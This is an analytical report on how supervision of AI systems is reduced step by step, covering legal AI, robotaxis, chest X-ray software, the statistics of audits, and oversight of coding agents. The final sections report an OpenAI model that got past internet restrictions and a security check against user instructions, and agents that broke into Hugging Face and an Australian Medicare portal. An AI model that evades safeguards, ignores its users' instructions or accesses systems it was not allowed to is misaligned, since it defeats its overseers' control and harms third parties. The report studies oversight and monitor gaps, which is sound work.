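The law firm Garfield.Law uses AI to draft reminder letters, formal demands and court documents for small businesses trying to recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised the firm, which it called the first authorised firm to provide legal services through AI.

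The regulator restricted what the system does more than how much its work must be checked. The system doesn't propose case law, which language models are especially likely to invent, and it takes a step only if the client approves it. Within those limits, the firm decides how much its lawyers check. The lawyers started by checking every output in live claims. Co-founder Philip Young, a former commercial litigator, planned to move to checking a sample, with more attention to riskier work.

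The regulator didn't say in its announcement how many claims the firm had to check before it could reduce checking, or what error rate would be low enough. It relied instead on named solicitors, who remain responsible for everything the firm produces. This gives the firm's owners a strong reason to be careful, but nobody outside the firm can tell whether it has reduced checking for good reasons.

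A debt claim also gets some checks that a prescription doesn't. The client knows whether the invoice is genuine, the debtor can dispute it, and a judge decides a contested claim. These checks could catch many of the errors a sample would miss, such as a wrong amount. They are weakest when the debtor doesn't reply, because the claimant can then usually get judgment without a hearing. It would therefore make sense for the firm to concentrate its sampling on these default cases, even though they look easy.

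### Driverless cars in California

Nobody can approve each turn of a steering wheel in advance, so supervision of a driverless car starts with a human on the loop. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment (use by the public). To carry paying passengers, a company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission.

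To test without a safety driver, a company must certify that it has tested its cars under controlled conditions that resemble those where they will drive. It also needs a communication link with remote staff and a plan for how police and firefighters should deal with the car. Before deployment, it must certify that it is satisfied, based on its own tests, that the cars are safe for public roads. The DMV can refuse or ask for more. But the 2018 rules that created these stages don't set a maximum crash rate or a minimum number of miles. In 2025 the DMV proposed a minimum test distance for each stage.

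Companies that test self-driving cars in California have to report every time a safety driver takes over or the system gives up control. These "disengagements" resemble the disagreements in Utah's pilots and are just as hard to interpret. A company that tests on wide, quiet streets will report fewer than one that tests in central San Francisco, regardless of which has better software. A nervous safety driver will also take over more often than a careless one.

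Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, received the first permit to test without a safety driver in October 2018. Cruise, owned by General Motors, got permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, but only in part of the city, at night, at up to 30 miles an hour and in good weather. In August 2023 the commission let both companies run paid services across the city at all hours, and Waymo could charge for driverless rides there for the first time. Regulators can therefore widen a system's independence by place, time and weather even after the safety driver has left the car.

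Two months later, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but still hit her. It then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for testing without a driver, because it considered the cars unsafe and said the company had misrepresented safety information. It left the permit for testing with a safety driver in place. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

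The stages let the DMV put people back in the cars instead of choosing between a total ban and doing nothing. The crash also shows why a good record on ordinary driving can be misleading. The most serious mistake was trying to pull over with a person under the car, a situation that test drives would almost never produce.

Waymo's driverless cars still have some human supervision. Remote staff can advise a car when its software flags a confusing situation, such as an unusual road closure, but the software keeps control of the driving. This is escalation, and it has the usual weakness that staff may never hear about a situation the software has misinterpreted with high confidence.

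### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, lets its chest X-ray software, ChestLink, report only one kind of scan independently, instead of gradually reducing checks on all of its reports. If ChestLink is highly confident that a scan is normal, it writes the report alone. A radiologist reports every other scan. In 2022 ChestLink received the CE mark that medical devices need for sale in the EU. Oxipit says ChestLink was the first autonomous medical imaging software to get one.

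The certificate allows the company to sell the software for autonomous use, but it doesn't require hospitals to use it that way. Oxipit describes three steps for introducing it. The software first analyses a hospital's old scans, to show how many it could have reported and what it would have missed. It then writes reports that radiologists check. Finally, it reports normal scans on its own. The first step is inexpensive and harms nobody, and it tests the software on the hospital's own patients and machines. None of the three phases in Utah's first pilot includes such a step, although Doctronic compared its AI with clinicians in 500 past urgent-care consultations before it applied.

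In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Louis Plesner and colleagues tested ChestLink on past scans of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Three chest radiologists decided which scans were really abnormal.

| | ChestLink | Original radiology reports |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scans recognised | 99.1% | 72.3% |
| Critically abnormal scans recognised | 99.8% | 93.5% |

ChestLink achieved this by being very cautious. It cleared only 120 of the 429 normal scans, or 28%. It also cleared ten abnormal ones, one of them critical. Working alone, it would have taken 130 scans off the radiologists' list, about 8.5% of the total, and one in 13 of those would have been abnormal.

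Both this figure and the sensitivity of 99.1% are correct. This one sounds worse because most of these hospital patients had something wrong with them, so there were few normal scans to clear. In a family doctor's practice, where Oxipit expects up to 80% of scans to be normal, the same software might clear about 22% of all scans, and a much smaller share of the cleared scans would be abnormal. As well as the sensitivity, a hospital therefore needs to know how many of the scans that nobody will read are likely to be abnormal among its own patients, and how serious those abnormalities are.

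The radiologists' lower sensitivity supports using the software, but the comparison may overstate how much they missed. A radiologist may leave out a minor finding because it doesn't matter to the patient's treatment, and the comparison would count this as a miss. The result for critical scans is more persuasive, because radiologists would rarely leave those findings out on purpose. The study also used past scans, so it couldn't show how well radiologists would read the remaining scans once the software handled the clearest normal ones.

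This approach has a practical advantage over Utah's because ChestLink can save a hospital some work by handling only the easiest scans alone, without ever moving on to difficult ones. The saving may be small, as in Denmark, but a hospital can measure it before letting the software work alone. As with other forms of escalation, radiologists would still need to read a random share of the cleared scans to find mistakes the software made with high confidence.

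### The five paths compared

Of these five paths, only Legion's has a published agreement rate that reviewers must reach before supervision is reduced. The others depend more on the judgement of a regulator, a firm or a hospital.

| | Starting scope | Release condition | Who judges it | What supervision remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, Utah | Renewals of about 190 drugs, with a physician approving each one | 250 prescriptions in each drug group, and benchmarks without a published pass mark | The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | Retrospective review for 1,000 patients, then 5–10% of renewals a month; escalation by the AI, patients and pharmacists |
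| Legion Health, Utah | Renewals of psychiatric maintenance drugs for stable patients, with a physician approving each one | Over 98% agreement on 250 requests, then over 99% on the next 1,000 | The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, using physicians' reviews | Random monthly samples; immediate escalation for dangers such as suicidal thoughts |
| Garfield.Law, England | Debt claims up to £10,000, with a person checking every output | No published figure | The firm, under the eye of its regulator | Planned risk-based sampling; the client's approval of each step |
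| Driverless cars, California | Test drives with a safety driver | The company's certification that its tests show the cars are safe | The DMV, and the Public Utilities Commission for paid rides | Remote staff; reports to regulators; suspension of permits |
| ChestLink, Europe | An audit of old scans, then reports that radiologists check | A CE mark, then results that satisfy the hospital | The certifying body for sale, and the hospital for use | A radiologist reports every scan that the software doesn't clear as normal |

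## How much evidence is enough to reduce supervision?

Legion Health's AI can start sending prescription renewals to pharmacies without prior approval once physicians have reviewed 250 requests and agreed with the AI on more than 98% of them. How strict this standard is depends on how much 250 cases can reveal about the system's errors, and on whether a physician's agreement shows that a renewal was right.

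### The rule of three

Suppose a physician checks 250 renewals and finds nothing wrong. The AI may still make mistakes, because a system that errs occasionally can have a clean run by luck. If its error rate is p, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

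| Clean cases | Highest error rate still compatible with them |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

At an error rate of 1.2%, a system that handles 10,000 prescription renewals a month would make 120 bad ones. Whether that is tolerable depends on the drug, so the clinic should decide what rate it can accept before it decides how many cases to check. A clinic that handles 2,000 renewals a year would need 15 years to collect 30,000 error-free ones, which is one reason to pool results from many clinics.

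The rule assumes that the checked cases resemble the ones the system will later handle alone, and that the reviewer catches every error. If she catches only half of the errors, she sees them at half their true rate. The limit then doubles, so her 250 clean cases are compatible with an error rate as high as 2.4%.

### Testing a pass mark

Legion's system passes with up to four disagreements in 250. Four is a rate of 1.6%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.4% to 4%. At a true rate of 0.4%, a sample of 250 would contain four or more disagreements only about 2.5% of the time, and four or fewer would be about as rare at a true rate of 4%.

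We can also calculate how often a system with a known disagreement rate p would pass. The chance of exactly k disagreements is the number of ways to choose k cases from 250, times pᵏ(1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ. Adding the chances for zero to four disagreements gives the chance of passing.

| Disagreements in 250 cases | True rate 1% | True rate 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.11% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 20.47% | 0.38% |
| 2 | 25.74% | 1.47% |
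| 3 | 21.49% | 3.75% |
| 4 | 13.41% | 7.17% |
| Chance of passing | about 89% | about 13% |

A system that physicians disagree with three times in 100 has roughly a one in eight chance of passing the first stage, which seems to require fewer than two disagreements in 100. The second stage, for which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy allows nine disagreements in 1,000 requests, is much harder to pass by luck. A system with a true disagreement rate of 3% would almost never pass it, and one with a rate of 1% would pass it about 46% of the time. A system with a rate of 0.5% would pass both stages about 96% of the time.

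The two stages together therefore separate good systems from bad ones quite well. But in the second stage, physicians review a renewal only after it has gone to the pharmacy. If a system with a 3% disagreement rate reaches that stage, patients will receive about 30 prescriptions in 1,000 that physicians disagree with. The state could cut that number by two-thirds by ending the stage at the tenth disagreement, which settles the result and would come after about 330 cases on average.

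A release condition also needs a rule about repeat attempts. If a company could keep submitting new batches of 250 without improving its system, a system with a 3% rate would have about a 50% chance of passing at least once in five tries.

To make the first stage stricter, the state could allow at most one disagreement in 250 cases. Passing would show with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below 2%, but a system with a true rate of 1% would fail about 71% of the time. Allowing up to four disagreements in about 460 cases gives the same confidence, and that system would fail only about half the time. Checking more cases is the only way to pass more good systems without also passing more bad ones.

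### Agreement is not correctness

All these calculations treat the physician's opinion as the right answer. The American College of Physicians objected to this in a joint letter about the Doctronic pilot. The letter said that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe for independent use, and that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

Physicians disagree with each other. Suppose two careful physicians would differ on 5% of requests. An AI as good as either of them would also differ from its reviewer on about 5%, and would pass Legion's first stage less than 1% of the time. If a system does pass, its cases may have been unusually clear, or its reviewers may have been deferring to it. Nobody can interpret a 98% agreement rate without knowing how often physicians disagree about the same cases.

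A reviewer who works from the AI's notes also misses what the AI missed. In its May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy weighed the benefits of access to health records against how little information clinicians often have when they renew prescriptions. That comparison is fair if the aim is to match ordinary practice. But the rate at which reviewers agree with the AI would be the same whether or not the lack of records caused harm.

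Reviewers also rarely learn what happened to the patient. Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires it to report any harm from a renewal that it learns of, but a patient who ends up in hospital may never tell the company. The state could look for such harm directly by linking renewals to patients' later hospital admissions and blood tests, and comparing these patients with similar ones whose own doctors renewed their prescriptions.

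Outcome data would reveal errors that the AI and the reviewer both missed, but a study would need many patients because most bad renewals do no lasting damage and most hospital admissions have other causes. If 1% of patients normally go to hospital within three months, and the AI raised that to 1.2%, the study would need about 43,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Studies of more specific outcomes, such as a dangerous potassium level in patients on certain blood-pressure drugs, could need fewer patients because those outcomes have fewer other causes.

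Blind double review gives an answer sooner. Two physicians from outside the company judge the same requests with the full records, without seeing the AI's answer or each other's, and a third settles any disagreement. This shows how often physicians disagree and gives a better standard for judging the AI.

Having two physicians review the same cases also makes it possible to estimate how many errors both missed. Say the first finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, with 10 found by both. The first found two-thirds of the second's errors, so her 20 are probably about two-thirds of all the errors, for a total of 30. Together they found 25, so about five remain. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in much the same way. If some errors are hard for every physician to find, the true number is higher, so the estimate should be treated as a minimum. Because each case needs two full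 reviews, a clinic would probably do this only for a sample.

### What a monthly audit can detect

After reducing supervision, a clinic may check only 100 cases a month. If the error rate rises from 1% to 3%, the expected number of errors in that sample rises from one to three. An alarm set to go off at three or more errors would do so in about 8% of months when the error rate was still 1%, or roughly once a year. It would fail to go off in about 42% of months when the rate was 3%.

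Combining six months of checks makes the difference clear, because the clinic would expect six errors without the change and 18 with it. An alarm set at 11 errors would go off about 4% of the time if nothing had changed, and would miss the change about 3% of the time. But if the system handles 10,000 cases a month, it would make about 1,200 extra errors while the clinic waited. Checking 600 cases in the first month would detect the change just as reliably with the same total work.

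Sequential testing usually gives an answer with fewer cases. Abraham Wald developed it in the 1940s for inspecting goods. Instead of waiting for a fixed sample, the clinic updates a score after each case:

- It starts at 1.
- An error multiplies it by 3, because errors are three times as likely at a rate of 3% as at 1%.
- A correct decision multiplies it by 0.98, which is 0.97 ÷ 0.99.
- At 19, the clinic concludes that errors have risen. At 1/19, it concludes that they haven't, and starts again.

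These limits keep the chance of either mistake at about 5% in each round. Three errors in the first 15 cases would raise the alarm, while it would take 145 correct decisions in a row to conclude that the error rate had not tripled. On average, the clinic would need 200 to 250 cases to detect a tripled rate, compared with about 500 for a fixed sample of similar reliability. At 100 cases a month, the clinic would detect it two or three months sooner.

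A company that recalculates its agreement rate every day and stops when it looks good will pass too often, because the rate fluctuates. A sequential test allows repeated checks, but only if the company sets the stopping limits beforehand.

Some errors matter far more than others, so a sample can include more of the dangerous cases. Zabolotnii and colleagues recommend extra verification where an error would be clinically serious or where the ordinary rules have known weaknesses, and they consider it irrational to check every output equally. Imagine that 5% of a clinic's renewals are for blood thinners and that the AI gets 4% of those wrong. A random sample of 100 renewals would include about five for blood thinners and have an 18% chance of containing at least one of these errors. If the clinic instead chose 50 of the 100 from the blood thinner renewals, the chance would rise to 87%.

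The clinic must then correct for the uneven sample when it estimates the overall error rate. If it finds two errors among the 50 blood thinners and one among the 50 other renewals, the estimated overall rate is 0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.1%, not 3%. The clinic also learns less about ordinary renewals because it checked only half as many.

Counting incident reports takes less work than auditing, but a count is hard to interpret without knowing how many decisions the system made. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared reported incidents with 23.4 million miles that cars drove autonomously in California over 48 months. Incidents rose slightly and incidents per mile fell, but even four years of data were not enough to distinguish either trend from chance.

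### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

The problem is worst for harms that are rare and severe. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates that a fleet of driverless cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a single death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

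That is the easiest case, because it assumes no deaths at all. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed for more realistic tests.

| What the fleet must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
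| A rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row uses this formula, where λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ is the fleet's:

miles = λ₁ × (2.487 ÷ (λ₀ − λ₁))²

The 2.487 corresponds to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Because the gap between the two rates is squared, a small improvement is extremely hard to prove. A fleet with 5% fewer deaths, instead of 20%, would need to drive 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove safety by test driving alone. They recommended simulations, tests of particular scenarios, pilot studies, and regulations designed to change with the evidence.

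The evidence on injuries arrived much sooner than this might suggest, partly because, by the same formula, a large improvement takes fewer miles to detect. The formula is inaccurate when it predicts only a few failures, but an exact calculation shows that a fleet with 80% fewer injuries than RAND's benchmark would need only about 8 million miles to demonstrate that it was better. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Kusano and colleagues found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes for Waymo after 7.1 million miles.

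Waymo's *Safety Impact* reports that the company's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It also reports that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. They had about three of these more serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance could hardly explain so large a difference, even though three is a small number.

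Waymo collected and analysed these data itself, though it publishes them for others to check. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The reduction in reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample there was small. No other company publishes its driverless mileage, so IIHS couldn't calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors.

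Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison mostly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. Waymo cites some evidence against this from a study it carried out with the insurer Swiss Re, which compared 25 million driverless miles with human drivers in the newest cars. Waymo's cars still had 90% fewer injury claims. The choice of benchmark matters because a car can be safer than the average driver but less safe than a sober, attentive one.

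This evidence doesn't settle whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Waymo has now driven almost exactly the distance that RAND calculated a fleet with no deaths would need to drive to show this. But *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him. Even if that were the only death, the 95% upper limit on Waymo's death rate would be about 1.75 per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate that RAND used. That rate is also a national one, so it's a poor match for city streets. Waymo says that it hasn't driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths.

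Most of these miles came after regulators had let the cars drive without anyone at the wheel, so they couldn't have been the evidence for that decision. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes the usual solution, which is to start with a small fleet and expand it if there are no surprises. This limits how many people a hidden fault can hurt while the evidence accumulates. But it provides little early assurance about deaths, because a small fleet would probably have no fatal crashes even if it were several times more dangerous than human drivers.

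### When the software or the users change

Waymo's 271.3 million miles also combine many versions of its software and hardware. Waymo says that dividing the miles by version would reduce the statistical power of the comparison, and that it tests each new version separately before release. Pooling the miles is a reasonable way to measure how the service as a whole has affected crash rates, but it provides weaker evidence about a newly released version.

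A clinic faces the same choice with far fewer cases. Say it has 1,000 error-free renewals from the old model and 250 from the new one. If it assumes that the update changed nothing important, it can count all 1,250, and the upper limit on the error rate is 0.24%. If it treats the old results as worthless and counts only the new model's renewals, the limit is 1.2%.

Insurers often handle this with credibility weighting, which gives older data partial weight. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies the idea to driverless cars whose operating conditions change. If the clinic counted each old case as a quarter of a new one, it would have the equivalent of 500 cases and a limit of 0.6%. But the weight is a judgement, and a company that wants to keep its release has a reason to set it high. It would be safer for the regulator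 to set the weight before the update.

Doctronic expects its system to change during the pilot. According to its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the company plans to update clinical guidelines and safety parameters regularly and to use feedback from patients' outcomes in the AI's training. These changes may well improve the system, but they also mean that the first patient and the 250th may not have used quite the same one.

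New users can raise the error rate even if the software stays the same. Suppose an AI makes mistakes in 0.5% of renewals for most adults but in 4% for very elderly patients who take many drugs. If these patients make up 2% of the pilot, the overall rate is 0.57%, and a review of 250 cases would include only about five of them. If the clinic then opens the service to nursing homes and these patients' share rises to 30%, the overall rate becomes 1.55%, even though the pilot's results were accurate for the patients it covered.

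Waymo's driverless cars have driven millions of miles on city streets, but those miles could provide little evidence of how the cars would handle freeway construction. The company's published comparison with human drivers covers surface streets because its cars have driven relatively few miles on freeways. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how the cars handled construction sites. It did so even though federal data showed no Waymo incidents in Phoenix related to freeway construction.

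After an update, the clinic can check the new version without starting over by running both versions on 10,000 stored requests and having physicians review only those where the answers differ. If the versions disagree on 150, the review takes 15 hours at six minutes each, instead of 1,000 hours for the whole set. It shows whether the update fixed more errors than it introduced. It won't find errors that both versions make, and stored requests can't show how patients would answer a new version's questions. So the clinic would still need physicians to approve a first batch of live renewals, particularly for the drugs and patients where the two versions differed most.

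## How can people supervise AI agents that take hundreds of actions?

An AI agent may take 200 actions to finish one job, whereas a prescription renewal ends in a single decision. If a benefits office asks an agent to update its website, the agent might read files, search the web, edit pages, run tests and publish the result. Each action depends on what the agent found earlier. A person can check every action, a few of them or only the finished website, and will miss different errors in each case.

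### Small errors over long tasks

If an agent gets each action right with probability p, and one error doesn't affect whether another occurs, the chance that it completes a task of n actions without an error is pⁿ.

| Actions that are right | No error in 20 actions | No error in 200 actions | No error in 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 13% | under 0.01% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
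| 99.95% | 99% | 90% | 61% |

An agent that gets 99.5% of its actions right makes one error per 200-action task on average. To finish 90% of these tasks without an error, it could make an error in only about one of every 1,900 actions.

The formula overestimates how often the finished work will be wrong, because agents can repair many of their own mistakes. A programming agent that breaks something often finds out when it runs the tests. But one error can also spoil all the work that follows. If the agent misreads its instructions at the fifth action, it may carry out the remaining 195 flawlessly and still build the wrong thing, and a reviewer who judged each of those actions separately would have no reason to object.

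Actions that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. An agent that checks addresses may open a list of claimants, and an agent that maintains a website may publish a page. If the page contains the list, the office has leaked personal data. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) therefore recommends asking what outcome a sequence of actions is leading toward, as well as whether each action is allowed.

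Checking each action is also slow. At 30 seconds per action, checking 200 actions takes 100 minutes, and the reviewer has to stay at the screen while the agent works. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval of every file change and command by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says users couldn't start a large task and walk away.

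### Where a person can step in

Developers and deployers use six main arrangements, often several at once.

| Arrangement | What the person does | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for each action | Approves every change or command before it runs | How the actions combine |
| Standing permission | Lists actions that need no approval | Every use of a listed action, including harmful ones |
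| Approval of a plan | Reads the plan before the work starts | Departures from the plan, and anything the agent discovers later |
| Checkpoints | Approves irreversible steps, such as paying or publishing | Harm from steps that nobody put on the list |
| Monitoring by a second AI | Examines the sessions that the monitor flags | Whatever the monitor misses |
| Review of logs | Reads the record afterwards | Nothing in principle, but the harm has already happened |

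Standing permissions are easy to make too broad. A user who is tired of approving small Python programs may allow all Python programs, including ones that delete files or send data elsewhere. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule for commands by June 2026. It also reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% have rules that allow nearly any command.

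Checkpoints demand much less of people. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of a large sample of agents' actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a 200-action task would contain one or two, and a person approving only those could read them properly. The rate varies widely between agents, and one that answers customers may send emails all day. Someone also has to decide in advance which actions count as irreversible. A company can delete a public post, for example, but other people may already have copied it.

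Users seem to engage more with plans than with single actions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its permission requests. This doesn't show that people are better at spotting danger in a plan, because a user may reject a safe plan to get a different design. But a plan shows how the actions fit together, which a request to run one command doesn't.

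A deployer can also run the agent in a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) arranges such measures in four stages. The agent first only advises, then shares the work with people, then carries out limited tasks under review, and finally acts more freely within set policies. Fixed rules handle clearly forbidden actions, and a language model assesses ambiguous ones. Logs record the agent's goals, permissions and actions, and each human approval, at every stage. An agent should advance based on demonstrated reliability, but the framework sets no numerical condition for advancing. The paper illustrates the framework with an invented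 email agent but does not test the framework in practice.

### How people supervise Claude Code

Most of the data on how people supervise agents comes from the companies that sell the agents. Anthropic's study of autonomy covers late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions per turn, the stretch of work between the user's message and the point where Claude stops, also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%.

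Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. In this report's terms, they move from being in the loop to being on the loop. The Decoder is more skeptical, noting that experienced users give agents more freedom without intervening much more often.

The interruptions are weak evidence that users were watching carefully. When Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of them by reason, users had interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, but in 17% they had interrupted because they found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. The users who reached 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have been more trusting from the start.

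Among agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, some form of human involvement was visible in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Long tasks have more steps to approve, which probably explains part of the gap. Claude classified the actions. Anthropic couldn't see any review its customers did elsewhere, so the true figures may be higher.

Claude Code also stops to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This is a form of escalation, but Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

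### Tired users and an automatic check

In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for individual and team subscribers. A classifier examines each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking permission.

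Anthropic's main argument for the change is that people approve 97% of permission requests. That could be appropriate if almost all the requests are safe, so the company also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

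The published totals are enough to work out how the two checks overlapped.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the testers had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, they would have stopped six more commands, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. They rejected 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the missed commands seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

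The testers had less to lose than real users because they knew they were in a study and worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. A developer whose company's database was at risk might read more carefully. The experiment measured only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the classifier blocks safe ones. Gusto, a customer, saw at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of those blocks were justified.

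Anthropic's other evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among real sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The harm was also graded by an AI model. In a separate test, none of 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's latest models with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% of such attempts succeeded against those models even without safeguards, so auto mode can't have added much protection in that test.

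Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Given its own experiment, this makes sense only if the review is very different from a permission request. A reviewer who sees the whole change, knows what it will affect and has an hour to read it is much more likely to catch a problem than a user answering their sixtieth permission request of the afternoon.

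### The model that OpenAI paused

In July 2026, OpenAI described a model built to work alone for very long periods, which it was using internally on a limited scale. When this model met a restriction, it often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it, whereas earlier models usually gave up.

In one test, the user told the model to post its results only in an internal chat. The model instead followed the public instructions for its benchmark, which were to post results on a public site. It first spent about an hour finding a way past restrictions that should have kept it off the internet. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other participants had already seen it and used the idea in their own entries. In another case, a security check blocked the model from reaching other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model evaded the check and wrote in its comments that it was doing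 so.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. If the model seems to be bypassing a limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious evasion.

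This is a good example of graduated autonomy working in reverse, because OpenAI withdrew freedom it had granted and returned less of it under closer watch. It is weaker evidence that the new safeguards are sufficient, because testing the monitor on situations that have already gone wrong doesn't show how it handles a new kind of failure. OpenAI also graded the monitor's misses itself, and one of the "low-severity" cases was a command that would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine, and did no damage only because it timed out.

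### Three months to report a breach

The monitored model was only one of OpenAI's agents. In July 2026, agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't learn of the break-in until a week later, because its monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company later let its models run code again in a more limited way and assessed each workload before letting it resume. A significant number were still paused in August.

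While reviewing past runs after that incident, OpenAI found that an agent had also got into an Australian government website in June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents released to parliament:

- On 19 June, Australian time, an internal agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.
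- By 12 August, up to 54 days later, OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach internally.
- On 10 September, 29 days after that, OpenAI emailed a public address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours after the email arrived, the agency's staff saw it.

OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems hadn't detected the breach. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email.

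The agent was doing ordinary research, so neither the request nor the topic would have marked the session as dangerous. A review of logs covering "billions" of runs uncovered the breach. At one minute per run, one person would need more than 9,000 working years to review a billion. OpenAI uses AI models to read the logs, and said in the autumn that it was spending over $500,000 a day to examine about 50 petabytes of data. By then it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) adds that the review goes back to November 2025, so some of those organisations may have waited much longer than Services Australia to be notified.

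Monitoring during the run has shortened the delay. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon told the hearing an alarm now goes off if a model in training uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. He said this had let OpenAI warn the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, which is far better than 83 days. But the alarm provided only oversight, since it was not a control that kept the agent from getting in.

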